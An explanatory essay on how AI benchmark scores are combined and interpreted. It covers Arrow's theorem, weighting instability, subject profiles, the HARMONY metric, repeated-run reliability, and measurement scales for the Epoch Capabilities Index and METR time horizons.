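Somebody might hope to find a better rule for combining ranks. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few modest conditions, none exists. The theorem is about elections, but it also applies to benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. With at least two benchmarks and three models, no rule that uses only the rank orders can meet all of these conditions:

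- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of rank orders.
- **Consistent ranking:** if the rule places X above Y and Y above Z, it also places X above Z.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every benchmark places X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single benchmark always determines the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of X and Y depends only on how the benchmarks order those two, not on any other model.

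Mean win rate violates independence, as the example with nine tasks demonstrates. Majority voting on each pair of models satisfies it but can fail to give a consistent ranking:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 50 | 60 | 63.3 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 40 | 60.0 |
| Z | 40 | 60 | 70 | 56.7 |

Model X beats model Y on coding and writing, Y beats model Z on coding and mathematics, and Z beats X on mathematics and writing. Each model loses to another on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing them in pairs by majority produces a cycle with no winner.

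The arithmetic mean does rank the models in this table, in the order X, Y, Z. The theorem doesn't apply to the mean because the mean uses the distances between scores as well as their order. Averaging therefore assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another.

Suppose different questions on the mathematics test had spread the models further apart, so that Y scored 90, Z 60 and X 20. The order on every test is unchanged, but the means are now 66.7 for Y, 56.7 for Z and 53.3 for X. The choice of questions has moved X from first place to last. The geometric and harmonic means also depend on which questions are chosen.

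Putting tests on a common scale, for example by dividing each score by the test's standard deviation, makes the spreads equal. But this also sets how much a point on each test is worth, and it makes the result depend on which models are compared. Averaging is still reasonable when something outside the tests justifies treating their points as equal, such as knowing how much harm each kind of failure does. Otherwise, the test makers' choice of difficulty implicitly determines how much each test counts.

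### Varied tests and unstable rankings

To measure how much these hidden weights matter, Zhang and Hardt imagined replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models but should leave their order on that test unchanged. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score becomes

α × old score + (1 − α) × score from guessing

The second part is the same for every model, so adding random answers has the same effect on the ranking as giving the test less weight. A computer then searched for the mixture of random answers that would change the overall ranking most.

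Zhang and Hardt also measured each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. More diverse benchmarks tended to have a larger share of model pairs that could change order (correlation 0.96). At most about 12% of pairs changed order on SuperGLUE, whose tasks rank models similarly (diversity 0.13), compared with 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard (diversity 0.82).

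The 54% is a worst case, because the search could weight one test a hundred times as heavily as another. When the weights could differ by at most a factor of two, about 13% of pairs changed order. That is a better estimate of the effect a reasonable disagreement about weights could have, and it is still enough to rearrange the top of a leaderboard. The figures cover only the leaderboard's top 100 models, which were probably more alike in general ability than a full range of models would be.

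If every test ranks the models in the same order, the weights make no difference, but then one test would have been enough. People add varied tests to measure different abilities, and the more the rankings from those tests differ, the more the final order has to depend on someone's judgment of which abilities matter.

### When a majority gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method for every possible combination of rank orders, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues examined when simple majority voting gives a consistent ranking. They treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, and identified three patterns that prevent cycles (the first two require an odd number of measures):

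- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit on a line, such as from small to large. Each measure has a best point on the line, and models do worse the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings.** In any set of models, there is a group that all the measures place entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near agreement.** Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

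On MMLU's questions about human aging, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be placed on a line, here with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle, so that each measure ranks models lower as you move away from its top model in either direction. The earlier GPT-4 beat each of the other two models on two of the three measures, so it was the clear majority winner even though each model ranked first on a different measure.

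The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of measures on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With three measures, the result depended heavily on how similar they were:

| Measures | Cases with a consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
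| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The overall figure is high partly because four of the six available measures were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly an answer had to match the stored one, and such measures nearly always agree. The patterns were much rarer on OpenML, a collection of datasets for machine learning, where only four of 80 datasets fitted any of the three. The patterns guarantee a consistent majority ranking but are not required for one, and 40 of the datasets had such a ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle.

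Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majority results directly. If the results contain a cycle, they recommend looking for a model that beats all the others and, if there is none, publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 18 of the 19 remaining OpenML datasets, this shortlist was shorter than the full list of models.

A majority ranking can be consistent without being sensible. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 answered 65% correctly and GPT-3.5 only 40%, but GPT-3.5 won the comparison by two measures to one because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were 0.17 bytes shorter on average. Majority voting ignores the size of a difference, so two trivial advantages outweigh a large one. Whoever selects the measures can also influence the result by including several that are nearly the same.

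### Users who want different things

The voters can also be people, as on Arena. Its rating gives each model a single strength, as if all users had roughly the same taste. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The rating puts A, B and C at the top, so a user from the minority who tries the top three gets the three models they like least.

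More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rating uses only the vote totals for each pair of models, not who cast the votes. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population in which each pair gets the same share of votes as before, but the top three models, A, B and C, now include every user's favorite. Both populations produce the same rating.

They propose a requirement called *local stability*. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, which is more than the one third allowed for a list of three. Listing A, B and F would satisfy the requirement, since every user's favorite would be on the list.

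To test whether this matters in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena's data on 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of requests to simulate users. They assumed that each user's ranking resembled the ranking for one category. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, Arena's method violated local stability for both the top four and the top five models. When users varied more, it did so only for the top five. When they varied widely, there were no violations, because no large group agreed on an excluded model. The simulation doesn't establish how many of Arena's actual visitors are badly served, since it assumes that their tastes follow the category of request.

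The researchers' two alternative methods build the ranking in steps, each time looking for models that suit users the list does not yet represent well. In the simulation, both produced locally stable lists of every length, but the mathematical guarantee for rankings is much weaker. It limits the share of users who prefer an excluded model to roughly 64/*k* for a list of *k* models, so it guarantees nothing for lists of fewer than 64. Both methods also need to use each user's earlier answers to choose which models that user compares next, so Arena could not simply apply them to the votes it has already collected.

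## What does an average hide about strengths, weaknesses and reliability?

Two models with the same average score can be good at different things, or one can be much more uneven than the other. They can also differ in how consistently they answer the same question correctly. The individual test results contain most of this information, which averaging removes, but measuring consistency requires running the test more than once.

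### Different strengths behind similar totals

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. Lee breaks these scores down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was lower than Fable's 167. A company using the overall ECI to choose between the two for programming would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

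(Epoch AI's October figures for the two models were slightly higher, probably because it re-estimates all scores as new results come in. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*.)

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the model's capability, using its results in one subject. Astra's 170 means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, Fable's three-point lead in software engineering would mean a score about 6 percentage points higher if the slope were as gentle as WeirdML's (0.08), and about 16 points higher if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's (0.21).

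Gaps of two or three points are close to the limit of what the index can detect. Epoch AI gives o3, an older model, a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Scores for a single subject are probably less certain, since a model needs results on only two benchmarks to get one. A pattern that lasts for several generations is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest, although the mathematics gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

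Breaking a score down by subject helps only if the tests cover that subject. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cybersecurity score.

According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Astra and Fable 5.1 also tied at 53 points on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra at automating workflows and at software tasks on the command line. Astra cost $3.26 per task on average and Fable $7.63. A week earlier, version 4.1.1 had used different tests and put Fable five points ahead, though the models were the same.

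A higher total can also hide a decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects. Astra's analysis was better, but its presentation rating fell below Sol's, which was still the highest of any model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested a model on 40 industrial maintenance tasks with its reasoning on and off. The overall scores were similar, and the model got no better at retrieving data with reasoning on. But clarity rose from 61% to 92%, which would matter to an engineer who has to act on the model's reports.

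An average can also hide a sudden gain in one ability. Fable 5.2 scored 13.6 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On RoboDojo, where models control a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% on RoboDojo, so a buyer interested in robots would see a much larger difference between the two companies' models than a buyer interested in code.

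### How large the hidden differences are

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measures these differences. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which every question has labels for its subject, the skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers gave almost 33,000 English questions to 15 models with downloadable weights, then looked at pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most five percentage points.

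For each pair they calculated a *profile gap*, the average size of the difference between the two models' scores in each category, regardless of which model is ahead. Suppose one model leads by six points in reasoning and trails by four in knowledge. If the two categories count equally, the overall scores differ by one point and the profile gap is five.

The real pairs were similar to this example. Their overall accuracy differed by a median of 1.24 points, but the median profile gap was 5.02 points by skill, 4.70 by subject and 4.49 by cultural focus, and the largest gap was 8.46. Small categories produce some gap by chance, but the many questions fall into only three skill categories, so chance probably explains little of the 5.02-point gap by skill.

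The order of the models also depended on the subject. 29.5% of model pairs switched order between science questions and questions about art and sports. If the two rankings had been unrelated, about half of the pairs would have switched. General ability therefore still accounted for much of the order, as expected for models ranging from about 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. Models of similar size would probably switch more often.

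### Uneven results inside one benchmark

A score on a single benchmark is also an average, and the benchmark's name can be a poor guide to its contents. In BenchHub, 65.1% of the English questions fell outside their benchmark's stated subjects. ToolBench, a test of using software tools, has questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams. Some of these mismatches must be errors by the program that assigned the subjects, which was right only 87% of the time when the researchers checked it, but that error rate is far too low to account for most of them.

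The mix of subjects can also change between versions of a test. More than half of the English MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, covers the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean test may be worse at science rather than at Korean.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of how well a benchmark's average represents its parts, which they call HARMONY. The calculation has five steps:

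1. Divide the questions into *k* groups. A biology test might have groups for microbes, animals and plants. Group *i* contains a share *w*<sub>i</sub> of the questions, and the model's accuracy there is *a*<sub>i</sub>.
2. Calculate the overall accuracy, μ = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>.
3. Measure how close each group is to the overall accuracy with *K*<sub>i</sub> = exp(−((*a*<sub>i</sub> − μ)/*b*)²). This is 1 if the two are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.
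4. Turn the results into shares that add up to 1, with *p*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>i</sub>*K*<sub>i</sub> / (*w*<sub>1</sub>*K*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*K*<sub>k</sub>).
5. Calculate HARMONY = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>) / log *k*.

The last formula is *entropy*, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its maximum. HARMONY is 1 if all the groups have equal shares and 0 if one group has the whole share. *b* determines how far a group's accuracy can be from the average before the group loses most of its share. The value of *b* is 1.48 times the groups' typical distance from their median accuracy, but never less than two percentage points.

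These examples all have four groups of questions and an average of 70%:

| Accuracy in each group | Share of the questions | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 25% each | 1.00 |
| 72%, 71%, 69%, 68% | 25% each | 0.97 |
| 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% | 25% each | 0.97 |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 25% each | 0.79 |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.42 |

HARMONY detects the single weak area in the fourth example. But it gives the same value to a model whose results range from 68% to 72% and one whose results range from 50% to 90%, because *b* grows with the spread. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not intend it to measure the size of the variation. The last example gets the lowest value because almost all the questions come from one group, even though the average exactly matches every group's result. A low value is therefore a reason to look at the separate results, but it can't replace them.

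Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a program to group questions for which a model gives similar probabilities to possible outputs, so the groups can differ from model to model. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies often do not provide, but fixed groups based on the text of the questions gave similar results. The researchers applied the method to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). Benchmarks with a lower average HARMONY tended to have HARMONY scores that varied more between models, with a correlation of −0.79 between the average and the variance.

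The researchers then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that were too similar to others. For example, a model that gets 90% of drug questions and 50% of surgery questions right would score 82% on a medical test with 80% drug questions and 20% surgery questions, but 70% if the test were split equally. Rebalancing barely changed scores on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Scores changed substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, and many of these changes were statistically significant.

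Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY. The rebalanced score is also not necessarily better. If 80% of a hospital's questions really are about drugs, 82% is the right estimate there.

### The same average with different reliability

Suppose two models both score 90% on a test. The first always fails the same tenth of the questions and always gets the others right. The second has a 90% chance on every question, every time. A single run can't distinguish them, but five runs can:

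| Result on a question asked five times | Always fails the same tenth | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Right all five times | 90% | 59% |
| Right at least three times | 90% | 99.1% |
| Right at least once | 90% | 99.999% |

The 59% is 0.9<sup>5</sup>. In general, if *p* is the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly, then over all the questions

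- average score = mean of *p*
- chance of being right *k* times out of *k* = mean of *p*<sup>*k*</sup>
- chance of being right at least once in *k* tries = mean of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Researchers write the chance of being right on all *k* tries as pass<sup>*k*</sup> and the chance of being right at least once as pass@*k*. For two tries, pass<sup>2</sup> is the square of the average score plus the variance across tasks of *p*, the chance of being right on a single try. The average score alone is not enough to calculate that variance.

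Which model is better depends on how people use it. If a company has a model prepare the same sales report every working day, the first model will either always get it right or never do so, and the company will find out which on the first day. The second will get at least one report wrong in 41% of weeks, on unpredictable days. But if a program can check the answers, as it can with many mathematics problems, the second model is much better, because trying again nearly always works. The models differ only when they repeat the same task. On five different questions chosen at random, both have a 59% chance of getting all of them right.

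*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well AI agents interpret satellite images of changing land, provides a real case. The researchers ran each model three times on 226 questions. Three models had almost the same average:

| Model | Average score | Right all three times | Right at least once | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 174 questions | 192 questions | 34 questions |
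| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 164 questions | 200 questions | 26 questions |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 154 questions | 203 questions | 23 questions |

Astra ranks first if the answer has to be right every time and last if one right answer in three is enough. A difference of ten questions could be luck, but luck less easily explains why DeepSeek Flash gave both right and wrong answers on 49 questions and Astra on only 18.

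### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Most benchmarks are designed to find the hardest problems a model can solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how reliably models solve easy ones. Its 544 questions come in families of four closely related versions. In one question, the model has to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

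The original question in each family had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family, or set of versions of the same question. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

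Consistent failures could explain much of the drop from about 97% to 86%. A model that always failed the same 16 questions and passed the rest would also score 97%. If those questions belonged to 16 different families, it would pass only 88% of the 136 families. The stricter score reflects both chance failures on a particular try and consistent failures on some version of a question. Both matter to a user who expects a model that can count mugs in one picture to do so in the next.

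The researchers chose questions that had already caused failures, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The test is more useful for finding the remaining weaknesses. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

Even within visual perception, models are strong at some tasks and weak at others. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about the positions of objects in real scenes. On questions that compared positions, such as which object was closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models did not answer exactly the same questions, but a single score for vision would combine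 abilities that are better than most people's with some that are worse.

A model can also be inconsistent when only the presentation of a question changes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Arena*, tested models that choose quickly from a list of options without reasoning at length first. They reordered each list 12 times and measured how often a model kept its original choice:

stability = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

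With four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a model that keeps its choice 85% of the time has a stability of 0.8. Since a model can consistently choose the same wrong answer, Li and colleagues also removed the correct option and checked whether the model detected the change. They combined the two results into a reliability score for 18 models. The best-performing model ranked seventh in reliability, and the most reliable model ranked eighth in performance.

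Accuracy also leaves out what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, reports a *hallucination rate*, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted it didn't know. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while Astra's accuracy was only modestly higher. If both models knew the answers to half of 100 questions, Sol would give 46 wrong answers and Astra about 26. Both would have an accuracy of 50%, but a user could trust Astra's answers more.

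### When an average is what the user needs

One could reply that most people use a model for many different things, so an average is exactly what they want. This is true if their work resembles the mixture of tasks in the test. Consider two models:

| Model | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 72% | 71% |

For someone who does equal amounts of coding and writing, the average ranks the models correctly, and choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. Someone whose work is 80% coding would succeed 76% of the time with A and about 70% with B. A is the better choice for anyone who spends more than about 55% of their time on code. The average is therefore a good guide for people with mixed needs, but they need it least because the two models are almost equally useful to them.

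Even these users could raise their success rate to 76% by using A for coding and B for writing. Averages suit people who have to choose one model for everything, perhaps because a second subscription isn't worth the price.

The user's tasks may also be too easy for the ranking to matter. Zvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. Someone with varied but simple needs can ignore a gap between the two models on an index of hard tests. Someone with mostly simple tasks and an occasional very hard problem might want the stronger model for that problem alone.

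Averaging also lets successes make up for failures. That is reasonable when each task stands alone and somebody checks the result. An editor who reads 100 drafts and throws away the bad ones gets about 90 usable drafts from either of the two models that score 90%. It is less reasonable when the whole job depends on one ability, and a geometric mean or a minimum score fits better in that case. It is also less reasonable when one serious mistake outweighs many successes. If each correct payment saves a company $1 and each wrong one costs $20, a model that is right 90% of the time loses the company $110 on every 100 payments. The model would have to be right more than 95% of the time to save money.

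## Can a score say how large an improvement is, or how fast AI is progressing?

The runners who finish first, second and third in a race may be a second apart or a minute apart. Their places form an *ordinal scale*, which gives an order but no distances. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A *ratio scale*, such as length, also has a true zero, so a two-meter plank is twice as long as a one-meter plank.

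Common statements about AI need different scales:

| Statement | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Ordinal |
| Progress was twice as fast this year as last year | Interval |
| Model B is twice as capable as model A | Ratio |

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for the number of questions solved, but not for ability. A model that scores 60% has solved twice as many questions as a model that scores 30%. But as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, somebody who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is not 50% better at math than somebody who gets 4.

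The distances between scores depend on which questions the test's makers included. Suppose three models come out a year apart. The first can solve only easy questions, the second can also solve medium ones, and the third can solve everything:

| Test | Easy, medium and hard questions | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 30, 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| B | 10, 30, 60 | 10% | 40% | 100% |

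The same models show progress that slows down on test A and speeds up on test B, but both tests rank them in the same order. This is why a benchmark is much better evidence of which model is better than of how much better it is.

Real benchmarks have the same weakness. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its main tiers. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points could mean that models had become much better at mathematics in general, or that a model had picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. Somebody would have to look at the problems to find out.

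Ratings based on wins and losses do better in one respect, because a 100-point lead on the chess scale means the same expected score whether the players are beginners or masters. Lewis accepts that the underlying Bradley–Terry strengths are a true ratio scale of the odds of winning. Winning is most of what people mean by being good at a game, but this isn't true of other tasks. A model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests may be only slightly better each time.

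### Where the ECI gets its intervals

Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. Epoch considers the absolute slope of a trend meaningless because the size of a point is arbitrary, but it treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, an inference that requires an interval scale.

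Lewis argues that the index isn't one, in four steps:

1. Benchmark results are good evidence of which model is more capable, but they do not contain the distances between capabilities.
2. The ECI obtains distances by assuming that scores follow a logistic curve as capability rises. On that curve, a score of 50% means that the model is level with the benchmark, 27% that it is one unit below, and 88% that it is two units above. Going from 27% to 50% is therefore one unit of progress, and going from 27% to 88% is three.
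3. Epoch AI chose the logistic curve because it is the usual one. A different curve can fit the scores about equally well and give different distances.
4. The calculation also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

To see how much the curve matters, compare the logistic curve with a straight line, on which every percentage point counts the same. Here the gain from 27% to 50% is one unit on both:

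| Gain in score | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

The two curves agree in the middle but differ near the top, where a seven-point gain equals a full unit on one and less than a third of a unit on the other. Ho and colleagues tried both when they developed the method, cutting the line off at 0% and 100%. According to Lewis, the two explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in the scores, so neither fit meaningfully better.

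The choice of curve probably has little effect on the broad trend. Lewis replaced the ECI scores with the models' ranks, which discards the distances between models, and the ranks still had a correlation of about 0.97 with the scores. The curve matters more for single gaps, such as whether one release was a bigger step than the next. Lewis also concedes that some scales are worse than others, since capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. But even a much more reasonable scale can give the wrong answer about whether progress has doubled.

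A more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because people write new ones to distinguish between current and upcoming models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks measured smaller and smaller differences, scores could rise just as steadily as before. The calculation can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress only by relying on step 4, the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve.

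### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon seems to avoid these difficulties because it uses ordinary units of time. METR times experts as they complete a set of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single one was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The sets range from 66 single-step tasks that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress if they have eight hours.

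The models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR then fits a curve that links the chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is again the logistic function, and α is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and, with natural logarithms, equals *h* divided by 4<sup>1/α</sup>.

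When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest on record, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a curve with an α of about 0.58, which would predict success on about 72% of one-hour tasks and 40% of ten-hour tasks. At 80%, Opus 4.5 was about level with older models, so how much of an advance it was depended on how reliable the user needed it to be.

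The estimates are less certain for long tasks because the set contains few of them. The upper limit of the range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By April the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, according to Globaia.

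Lewis found that a model's time horizon is close to a simple function of its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes. Each additional 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon. This follows from METR's equation, which is nearly the same as the ECI's, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. When every model takes the same test, this kind of equation gives models nearly the same order and spacing as their raw scores. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

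So the ECI's straight line and METR's famous exponential curve are compatible. Epoch AI noted when it launched the index that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, illustrate this:

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 426 minutes |
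| The same, in doublings | | | 1.3 |
| ECI | 150 | 155 | 5 |

(The 293 minutes come from the newer version of METR's test.)

Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than the step from nothing to Opus 4.5. If minutes were an interval scale of capability, one product update would have been a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, which Lewis considers absurd. A similar result follows for any quantity that doubles every six months, because its growth over the latest six months equals everything before. The figures for Opus 4.6 are uncertain and somewhat above the trend, and at 80% reliability the step was only 40% as large as everything up to Opus 4.5.

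How two improvements compare also depends on the scale. Measured by time horizon in minutes, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On Ho and colleagues' index, it was about twice as large, though there was little data on GPT-3. Many people who had used the models thought the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was the smaller of the two.

#### Is working time a meaningful unit?

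Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than AI. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. Someone who has memorized the multiplication tables answers a multiplication problem at once, while a child has to work it out. Either might need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour, but few would say that the student is thousands of times better at math. Studies of how long people take on tests fit this pattern, since greater ability divides the time by some factor.

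The length of a task depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside experts at tasks taken from METR's code, so a "two-hour task" might take 12 minutes for someone who knows the program. This affects the level of the horizon far more than its growth. If every task took half as long, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same.

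In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the premise of measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. One of the tasks, writing software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts almost 24 hours on average. It comes with a 3,000-word specification, which many day-long jobs lack. METR has often warned that results on its fairly tidy tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity do not carry over directly to other work.

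A time horizon in minutes is meaningful as a description of the tasks a model can complete, but much less so as a unit of intelligence or economic value. Lizka trusts time horizons more than most benchmark scores because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can take over jobs twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful. But usefulness hasn't followed the horizon closely. As the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, the results of METR's trials with programmers went from a slowdown of about 20% to an uncertain speedup of about the same size.

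### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI got the rates of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models by drawing a straight line through the models of each type that set a new record for that type. The 10 non-reasoning models run from GPT-4 (March 2023, 126 points) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025, 138 points). The 13 reasoning models run from o1-mini (September 2024, 137 points) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026, 162 points).

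Early scores are uncertain, but probably not by enough to remove the difference. Even if GPT-4's true score were 121, the bottom of its 90% interval, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be less than 9 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the finding on three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Using the logarithm meant that a steady exponential would count as no acceleration. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each to the models released up to some point, tested how well it predicted the next six months, then added another release and repeated the test.

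Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Lewis offers a different explanation for the bend in the trend. New benchmarks multiplied in 2024, most of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Suppose models gain 12 points every year in reasoning and 4 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 8 points a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 90%, the index rises by about 11 points a year, even though the models are improving no faster in either area.

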